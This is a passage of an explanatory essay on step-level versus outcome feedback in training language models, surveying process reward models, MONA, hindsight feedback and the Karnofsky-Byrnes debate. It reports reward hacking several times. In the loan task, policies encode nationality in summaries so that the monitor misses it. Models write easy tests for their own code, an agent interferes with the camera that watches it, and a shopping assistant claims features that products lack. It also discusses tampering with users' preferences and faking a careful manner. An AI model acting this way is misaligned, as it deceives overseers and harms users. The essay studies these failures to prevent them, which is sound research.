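The Qwen study addresses this by labeling each solution twice, once with rollouts and once with the model judge, and keeping it only if both place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on those did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

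In that comparison, the filter reduced the data needed but didn't clearly beat the judge. The final PRMs, which used a larger filtered set, did better. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, and it found the mistake in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. The judge model scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench. The small PRM therefore did more than copy its judge, and the rollouts may well have helped by removing solutions the judge had mislabeled.

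Hard and soft labels performed alike on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were substantially better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so giving a sound step 0.6 because the completer sometimes fails later blurs the distinction. They also tried stricter hard labels on unfiltered data, requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step was labelled correct, and results got worse as the requirement rose. This is a little surprising, since the lenient rule accepts the false line about the pens. Perhaps rejecting sound steps on hard problems does more harm than accepting false ones.

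Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, partly confirm the diagnosis but partly rebut the conclusion. They compared rollout labels with human ones on ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions. Rollouts placed the first mistake too early mainly on problems that the completer rarely solved. They placed it too late when the completer could repair the first mistake and failed only after further ones. For the stronger of two completers they examined closely, these late placements were concentrated on problems that it usually solved.

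They make the correction without human labels or a larger judge. They avoid problems that the completer rarely solves, and they divide a step's rollout estimate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves the pen problem 80% of the time from scratch, a sound opening line with an estimate of 0.8 gets 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the false second line gets 0.625/0.8 = 0.78. They use these corrected soft labels near the point where the rollout estimate first drops to zero, and hard labels for earlier steps.

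Trained on 197,000 solutions labelled this way, the corrected PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, above the 56.5 for PRM800K and about twice the 28.9 for Math-Shepherd's data. Rollouts therefore don't always give poor results. But on OlympiadBench the corrected PRM scored 45.9, while the PRM trained on human labels scored 50.7, and it accepted only 47.8% of the flawless solutions there, while the human-labelled one accepted 87.3%. It remains weakest on hard problems, where a completer's failures are least informative about the step. Its overall score is also well below the 73.5 of the filtered PRM, whose labels drew on a reader's judgement.

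### The same step rewards with a different horizon

So far, the outcome has been whether an answer matches an answer key that the policy can't influence. Scores computed from outcomes become riskier when the measure of success is flawed. A policy is *reward hacking* when it earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied hacks that need at least two steps, where an early step sets up a later one.

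The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA uses the shortest possible horizon, so training counts only the current step's own reward. For an action a in state s, this reward has two parts:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, which is the evaluator's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The policy can still learn to take actions that help much later, as long as the evaluator can see in advance why they would help.

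Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on two tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each task had two steps, with a reward after each. They trained some policies on the summed return and others on each step's own reward, using identical rewards in both cases.

In the programming task, the model first writes tests for a problem and then writes code. Another model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they cover the problem. The reward for the code is mostly the share of those tests it passes. Policies trained on the summed return learned to write easy tests, and their measured reward rose while their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Policies trained on each step's own reward earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The pattern held across ten training runs of each kind.

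For example, suppose demanding and undemanding tests are equally valid, so both earn the first reward, which has a weight of 0.1. The code then passes 60% of the demanding tests and all of the undemanding ones. (The pass rates are invented, and this leaves out some small penalties.) The summed return is 1.1 for undemanding tests and 0.7 for demanding ones. The first step's own reward is 0.1 for both, so training on it doesn't favor the undemanding ones.

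In the loan task, the model first summarises an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any reference to it. The model then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues made the data unfair on purpose. The "right" decision agrees with the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and with nationality in every case. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average for a policy that ignores nationality is

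0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Policies trained on the summed return did better than this and received almost no penalties from the monitor, so the summaries must have conveyed nationality in a form that the monitor didn't detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the decisions of the policies trained on the summed return changed too. Policies trained on each step's own reward scored about 0.4, and their decisions didn't change.

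Both groups of policies received process feedback in timing, since every step was rewarded. The same evaluators scored both groups using the same scales and criteria, and the groups differed only in horizon. Rewarding every step did not stop the hacking when the first step also got credit for what came later.

A third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole and can earn extra reward by interfering with the camera that watches it. The researchers varied the horizon gradually and found that longer horizons made this hack more likely. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though a suitable horizon could still avoid the hack. Training on each step's own reward also removed the hack from a policy that always used it, which suggests that the method does more than keep a policy from discovering the hack.

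The language-model results have some limits. The researchers told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to improve. In one loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. The model already tended not to mention nationality, so the monitor probably had little effect on how it learned to convey it. The hack also needed little coordination between the two steps early in training, and the policy only later found a version that relied on its own way of reading the summary. The researchers left an auction task out of the main results because ordinary training never settled on the collusion they had expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

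A drawback of this method is that the policy won't learn a good strategy if no evaluator can recognise it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

### Approval from running the task to the end

In those experiments the approval didn't depend on how the episode turned out. Farquhar and colleagues then made it depend on the outcome in a version of the loan task. After the policy wrote a summary, a frozen model (one no longer being trained) read it and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The policy still trained on each step's own reward, but the hacking returned, and changing the nationality changed the decisions again.

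This is a rollout estimate in which the frozen model completes each rollout. The short horizon keeps the policy from learning to coordinate with its own later step, but the policy can still learn which summaries lead the frozen model to the rewarded decision. The later outcome therefore affects the first step through the score instead of the return. It could not do so if the score came from a rater who read the summary and never saw the decision.

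Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval based on observed consequences, and name Math-Shepherd's method as an example. They also prove that if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, training on single steps produces a policy that also maximizes the full return. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training needn't make a policy incompetent. But when the reward is flawed, the policy that maximizes the full return may be the one that hacks the reward.

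They rank ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves the action if it would help.
2. The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the policy carries on.
3. The evaluator passes the prediction to a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result.
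5. The policy finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The policy finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The first experiments used the second kind, and the frozen model illustrates the weakness of the fourth. In the third, outcomes can still influence the scores through the forecasters. A trader in a prediction market might notice nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object. The evaluator would then unknowingly approve the hack.

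Even so, rollouts are not dangerous for the pen problem. If the continuations end in 18, they are right by the measure the developer cares about, and the worst result is some credit for a false line. By contrast, the loan decisions matched labels that the designers did not want the policy to reproduce.

### The case for showing evaluators what happened

An evaluator who has to predict outcomes can also be misled, and the policy may learn to mislead them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this is a serious flaw in ordinary RLHF, where people rate an answer before they have seen its consequences. They propose *hindsight feedback*, in which the evaluator sees the outcome, or a simulation of it, before judging the answer.

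Their main task is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options or buys nothing. The assistant can see the full list of features, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true benefit as follows:

- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a product without the needed feature scores −1;
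- buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. In one condition it judged each conversation right after deciding what to buy, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the customer's need. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Satisfaction rose during training in both conditions. True benefit also rose with hindsight, but with immediate judgements it fell below zero because the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked.

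Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained assistants in ten scenarios. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
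| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows what an evaluator without hindsight would have seen, and it slightly favours the worse assistant. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem of partial observation, which arises here because true and false claims about a television look alike until the television arrives. The people in this study tested the assistants but did not train them, so the study doesn't establish how well feedback from real customers would work.

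The effect on *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was much smaller. On one benchmark where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667. The training covered only shopping, so any improvement had to carry over from that domain.

Hindsight feedback changes the information the evaluator has. The evaluator gives one judgement on a whole conversation instead of scoring individual steps. The only similarity to rollout estimates is that both use what happened later.

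Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues. They agree that sycophancy needs a remedy, but treat it as a single-step hack, which MONA does nothing to prevent. They cite the loan task as an example of what can go wrong when approval depends on outcomes. For future systems that plan better than people, they would keep relying on evaluators' forecasts and improve them by other means, such as giving evaluators better tools for judging each action.

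The two sets of results are compatible because they involve different kinds of outcomes. The assistant can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. The simulation of the outcome also doesn't use the conversation, so even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to distort the conversation. The assistant can influence only which product the customer picks, and the goal is for the customer to pick a suitable one. In the loan task, by contrast, the outcome score rewarded what the designers wanted to prevent. Neither paper tests a task where a policy could both mislead an evaluator who has to forecast the result and set up a false success for one who waits to see it.

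## Which property each claimed advantage of process feedback depends on

The dispute over hindsight concerns the claim that process feedback gives a model no reason to rig later results. Researchers also claim that process feedback locates errors, rewards reasoning people endorse, and works when nobody can check the outcome. They say outcome feedback takes few resources and is hard to exploit. Each of these claims holds for some schemes, but we can't tell which schemes from the words "process" and "outcome".

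### Locating errors

As Lightman and colleagues argue, step labels show where a solution first went wrong, which a single verdict leaves out.

Suppose a problem is so hard that 95% of a model's solutions contain an error. Learning that one more solution is wrong provides only about 0.07 bits of information (−log₂ 0.95), because that was almost certain already. If the solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning which step it was in provides about 3.3 more bits (log₂ 10).

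Process feedback can locate a mistake only if the evaluator recognises the false step and the feedback identifies it. Labelling every step doesn't guarantee this. When a solution's answer is wrong, the ORM labels of Uesato and colleagues are 0 at every step, so they don't show where the mistake is. Checking every step doesn't guarantee it either. The process reward that Palandye and colleagues used compares each step with a reference solution, but the policy receives only the share of steps that match. A score of 0.75 on a four-step solution doesn't show which step failed.

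A single number given at the end can also show where the first mistake is, if it counts the correct steps before that mistake. But a policy-gradient algorithm that applies the number equally to every step does not use this information.

### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of using results as a proxy for it. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". An answer check would give this solution full marks, though Uesato and colleagues chose the example because it was bad.

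The advantage depends on evaluator information and the criterion, because someone has to read the steps and score each one by whether it is a good step. Under the PRM800K instructions, a step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context to avoid a negative label, and it could contain only calculations that are easy to verify. A correct leap that is hard to check therefore gets the same label as a false statement. A developer who wanted to encourage such leaps could keep the same labelers, solutions and timing, and change only the instructions.

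Rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's are also called process supervision, but they are based on a different criterion. A policy trained on them can get a separate reward for each step, although nobody has endorsed any of the steps.

One score at the end can provide part of this advantage. If a reader gives 0 to every solution that contains a false line, the policy will write fewer false lines over many attempts. This takes more attempts than step labels would, because training also makes the policy less likely to write the sound lines in those solutions.

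More reliable reasoning steps may also make a system's confidence more informative. Uesato and colleagues let their models decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. This cut the rate of wrong answers about fivefold for a model trained on human-written solutions, but only about threefold for one trained on answer checks. They suggest that the reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are more reliable, but say this needs further study.

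Uesato and colleagues also object to the whole argument. The steps a model writes may not be the reasoning that produced its answer, since most of the computation happens inside the network. They think this matters most when a model might be deceptive.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the written steps are for. A student who reads a correct explanation benefits from it however the model found the answer, and someone who gets an answer with its sources can check them. But a developer who approves an agent's plan because the written reasoning looks harmless is using the text as evidence of what the agent will do. Scoring that text more often, or on a finer scale, improves the text but doesn't make it better evidence, and training pressure on private reasoning can make it worse evidence.

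Uesato and colleagues make an exception for strictly modular systems. If one model selects the relevant facts and a second model sees only that selection, the second model's conclusion must come from the written facts and what it already knew. The text still doesn't show how either model did its part.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

An AI system *tampers* with its feedback when it corrupts how it is scored to get a higher score. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that repeatedly advises the same users. If training maximises total satisfaction, the assistant may learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate individual actions instead, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it.

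Suppose the assistant advises a user once a week for four weeks. Straightforward advice earns a rating of 0.7 every week, or 2.8 in total. If the assistant instead spends the first week nudging the user towards simpler tastes, it earns 0.6 that week and 0.9 in each of the other three, or 3.3 in total. Training favours the nudge if it credits the first week's advice with the four-week total, but favours the straightforward advice if it credits the first week's advice with only that week's rating.

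This argument has two conditions, and a scheme can fail either one while still rating every action:

- *The algorithm must not credit an action with later rewards.* A developer could collect a rating every week and train on the sum. The policy would get a reward at each step, and the nudge would still win by 3.3 to 2.8.
- *The score must not depend on what the action led to.* A developer could wait until the end of the month and then ask the user to rate the first week's advice on its own. By then the nudge has changed the user's tastes, and the user may give it 0.9.

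In the MONA experiments, reward hacking occurred when either condition failed. Even when both hold, the assistant may change the user's preferences as a side effect, though training does not optimize for this. The assistant can also learn to raise its current rating through flattery, which takes only one step.

Uesato and colleagues argue that keeping outcome feedback and penalising tampering works only when people can detect the tampering. A slow change in a user's preferences is hard to measure, and many harmless-looking decisions can add up to a large effect. Developers who fix the most noticeable problems first may leave the subtler ones in place.

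### Two proposals with one name

A more detailed version of the tampering argument comes from Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out the idea in a long exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, then reconstructed it. Combining the two accounts, the scheme works like this:

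1. The model has a limited time to decide on its next action, and then proposes one.
2. Most of the time it simply takes that action, and the result has no effect on training.
3. At random points, the developer stops it and has it generate several alternative proposals. Raters question it about its reasoning and choose the proposal that looks best, "without knowing how they will turn out".
4. Training then adjusts only the thinking that went into that proposal, and leaves earlier steps alone.

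Karnofsky claims a fairly modest benefit for process feedback. The model may have many opportunities to misbehave, but training never rewards it for misbehaviour that worked. At worst, he says, it learns to do things that look better to people than they are.

Byrnes found a gap in an early version. Suppose the model has internet access while it thinks, breaks into a website to read a textbook without paying, and makes a better proposal as a result. The raters prefer that proposal, so training also rewards the break-in. Karnofsky replied that the developer could remove the browser and other tools while the model generates proposals for an audit. Byrnes's reconstruction goes further by isolating the model whenever it thinks. Karnofsky agreed with the reconstruction but suggested a simpler way to set it up.

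Byrnes points out that the scheme would still count as process-based if a model thought for five hours with nobody watching and then proposed a single email. Karnofsky says he doesn't need any method for inspecting the model's internal workings.

Ought's proposal would rule this out. Stuhlmüller and Byun want developers to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, and to limit both uninterpretable computation and the uninterpretable information that passes between parts. In one of their examples, a person wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. The person clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each study is relevant and well designed, discards the ones that fail, and combines the rest. People can demonstrate or correct each of these parts separately.

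Stuhlmüller and Byun don't think dividing a system into named parts is enough. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has one network that represents the situation, another that predicts how it will change, and a third that evaluates it and suggests moves. But training optimises all three together for reward, so the second network doesn't have to contain a model of the game that a person could understand.

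Both proposals are called process-based, but Karnofsky's scheme controls which consequences can influence training, while Ought's limits how much reasoning can be hidden. A model that spends five hours on a hidden plan can satisfy Karnofsky's conditions but not Ought's. A system of short, understandable parts would fail Karnofsky's conditions if the raters of each part knew how the whole task had turned out.

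### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's scheme solves its intended problem, training that gradually strengthens unnoticed harmful behaviour, but he has two objections to relying on it.

His first concerns *goal misgeneralisation*, where a model learns to pursue something that correlated with reward in training but isn't what the developer wanted. Raters care about consequences, so a capable model has to predict consequences to predict which proposals they will like. A model with goals about the future may therefore make proposals that raters like, and training would strengthen those goals. If the model later gets a chance to pursue them against the raters' wishes, it may be too late to correct it.

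Karnofsky thinks this is possible but less likely when training never rewards unintended behaviour. He also suggests that process feedback may leave fewer misleading goals for a model to adopt. Byrnes replies that this might be true but would show only that outcome feedback is worse. The two also expect different kinds of AI. Karnofsky is hopeful about systems that learn mostly by predicting human text, although he thinks his argument also holds for pure reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to play a much larger part, and says that people with other expectations may reasonably disagree with him.

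The argument from identical observations helps explain why feedback alone can't determine whether training produces a model that cares only about approval or one that has long-term plans of its own. If the two models make the same proposals throughout training and answer the raters' questions in the same way, they get the same feedback, however often the raters score them and on whatever scale. Which model training produces depends on how the network learns, which isn't a property of the feedback.

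Byrnes's other objection is that process feedback can make an agent less capable. Suppose an agent has spent weeks tracing a fault in a large computer system and now proposes to open one old log file. A rater who spends an hour on the case may see nothing wrong with the proposal but have no idea whether that file is a better choice than a thousand others. Since the agent learns to propose whatever looks best to the rater, the rater has to recognise the useful file, not just accept it.

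The agent may also say it is unsure what the file contains when it already knows, because checking looks careful. The rater can't see whether the agent is really unsure, so it is hard to reward the agent for gathering information it needs. Some good actions also have reasons that no rater can follow. Byrnes mentions a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move was effective, although human experts would have discouraged it.

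Because audits are rare, they can be long, and raters can question the agent and use AI tools. Byrnes agrees that this reduces the problem but doubts that it removes it. In an online discussion of MONA, one of the researchers on Farquhar et al.'s MONA paper is more optimistic. If a rater carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the rater can approve going back at the next step. The agent would then be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The researcher would also show the rater the immediate result of each action. This answer is convincing for booking a table, but it doesn't help much with the log file, where the rater would need to know what the agent has learned over several weeks.

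An *alignment tax* is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a negative one, since it gave better results. This result is compatible with Byrnes's objection, because they didn't train a policy, let alone one with a short horizon, and because a person who checks a line of mathematics has nearly all the context in the lines above it. They also say that they don't know how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

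The drawback that worries Byrnes arises because the rater knows less than the agent and later success can't make up for the rater's mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, if opening a log file leads the agent to the fault, the reward for fixing the system also reinforces the decision to open the file. But the reward for a rigged result reinforces the action that rigged it in the same way. A developer who prevents tampering by stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions also loses this way to correct the rater's mistakes.

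Byrnes worries that he may have missed good answers to his objections. Farquhar and colleagues have since tested the idea, but on tasks too short to measure the drawback he describes.

### Working without outcomes

Ought's main practical argument is that some outcomes arrive too late to learn from. A developer can quickly find out whether a video kept someone watching, but not whether a policy worked over thirty years. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that AI will therefore get better at persuasion and other tasks with quick results than at long-range forecasting, government policy or AI safety research.

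People often trust a result before they can observe it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists estimate the age of stone tools by dating the surrounding sediment using traces of the Earth's past magnetic field.

This argument depends on an evaluator who can judge the work with the information available today, using a criterion that doesn't refer to the result. The number of rewards doesn't matter. An expert who reads a finished forecast now and gives it a single grade meets the requirement. If the expert waits thirty years and then grades each of its ten sections, all ten rewards come too late. Rollout labels don't work either, because they require an answer key, and none exists for a forecast about 2056.

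The argument also assumes that good parts make a good whole. If a forecast has twenty parts, each independently right 95% of the time, and one error spoils the whole, the forecast is right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Evaluators may also be wrong about what makes a part good, and without outcomes they may never find out. People trust a telescope's components partly because those components have been tested, so their trust still depends partly on outcomes, on a smaller scale.

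The advantage may not last once outcomes become available. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to tune every part of a system for some overall measure, after which the parts no longer make sense on their own. They hope a process-based system could protect itself by having one part reject such changes. A commenter on their post doubted this and asked why the people who maintain a system would build in that protection when they are under the same pressure. Another reply was that tuning for one measure can make a system fail in unfamiliar situations, which gives maintainers a reason to be careful.

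Some schemes fall in between. For a business adviser, Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest imitating decisions that look good to people beforehand, and using predicted long-term results only to choose between those that look about equally good. The predictions can then influence a decision without overriding people's judgement.

### Cheap and hard to exploit

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when developers have a reliable and complete way to evaluate results, and process feedback otherwise. One of their reasons is that outcome feedback takes less work to supply. The answer to a school maths problem takes 1 to 4 tokens to write down, while a full solution for a model to imitate takes hundreds. Training on either gave similar rates of wrong answers. Outcome feedback can also work when people lack the knowledge to judge each step. For example, a program can optimise the layout of a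 computer chip for power use and area, but judging each design decision would take an expert in chip layout.

These advantages come from the *checker*, the program or person that decides whether the result is good, not from giving only one reward. A Lean checker can label every tactic in a formal proof cheaply, and an invalid tactic is as hard to get past it as an invalid proof. A single reward can lack either advantage. Paying a mathematician to read an informal proof and give it one mark is expensive. A customer's rating of a whole conversation is cheap to collect, but a model can win a high rating by flattery or false promises.

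Uesato and colleagues' two conditions, reliability and completeness, are separate. A checker is reliable if it is right about what it measures, and complete if it measures everything the developer cares about. The answer check for the pen problem is reliable about the total. It is complete if the developer only wants the total, but not if the developer wants a solution to show a student.

How hard a checker is to exploit also depends on what the policy can do. An agent that can only make bookings can't add a reservation to an airline's database just by claiming to have made one, so checking the database is better than reading the agent's report. If the agent could edit the database directly, it could create a false record. Similarly, test results are weaker evidence about code if the model also wrote the tests. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this problem to grow because a more capable system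 has more ways to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, and at some point that may be easier than doing the task.

### Questions for describing a feedback scheme

The same label covers schemes with different advantages, so a useful description of a scheme has to answer more specific questions. The table applies these questions to Karnofsky's audits.

| Question | Karnofsky's audits |
|---|---|
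| What does the evaluator observe of the attempt? | The proposals and the model's answers to questions about them, but not necessarily the thinking behind them |
| What else does the evaluator have to go on? | Their own knowledge, and possibly AI tools |
| Does the evaluator know what happened afterwards? | No |
| What question does the score answer? | Which proposal looks best for the task? |
| Which points in the attempt get separate rewards? | A random sample of the model's decisions |
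| How many values can a score take? | Not specified, but a choice between two proposals has two |
| Does a reward model come between the evaluator and the policy? | Not in the basic version |
| Which later rewards count towards a decision? | None |
| What can the policy influence that the evaluator relies on? | The content of the proposals and the explanations it gives for them |

These answers make it easier to see what a change to the scheme would do. If the developer audited every decision instead of a sample, the policy would get more feedback, but the raters still wouldn't see the five hours of thinking. If the raters gave marks out of a hundred, they could express stronger preferences but wouldn't know more about the old log file. If the developer let the raters see a month of results before choosing, they would make fewer honest mistakes about which proposals work, but the model would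 again have a reason to rig those results.
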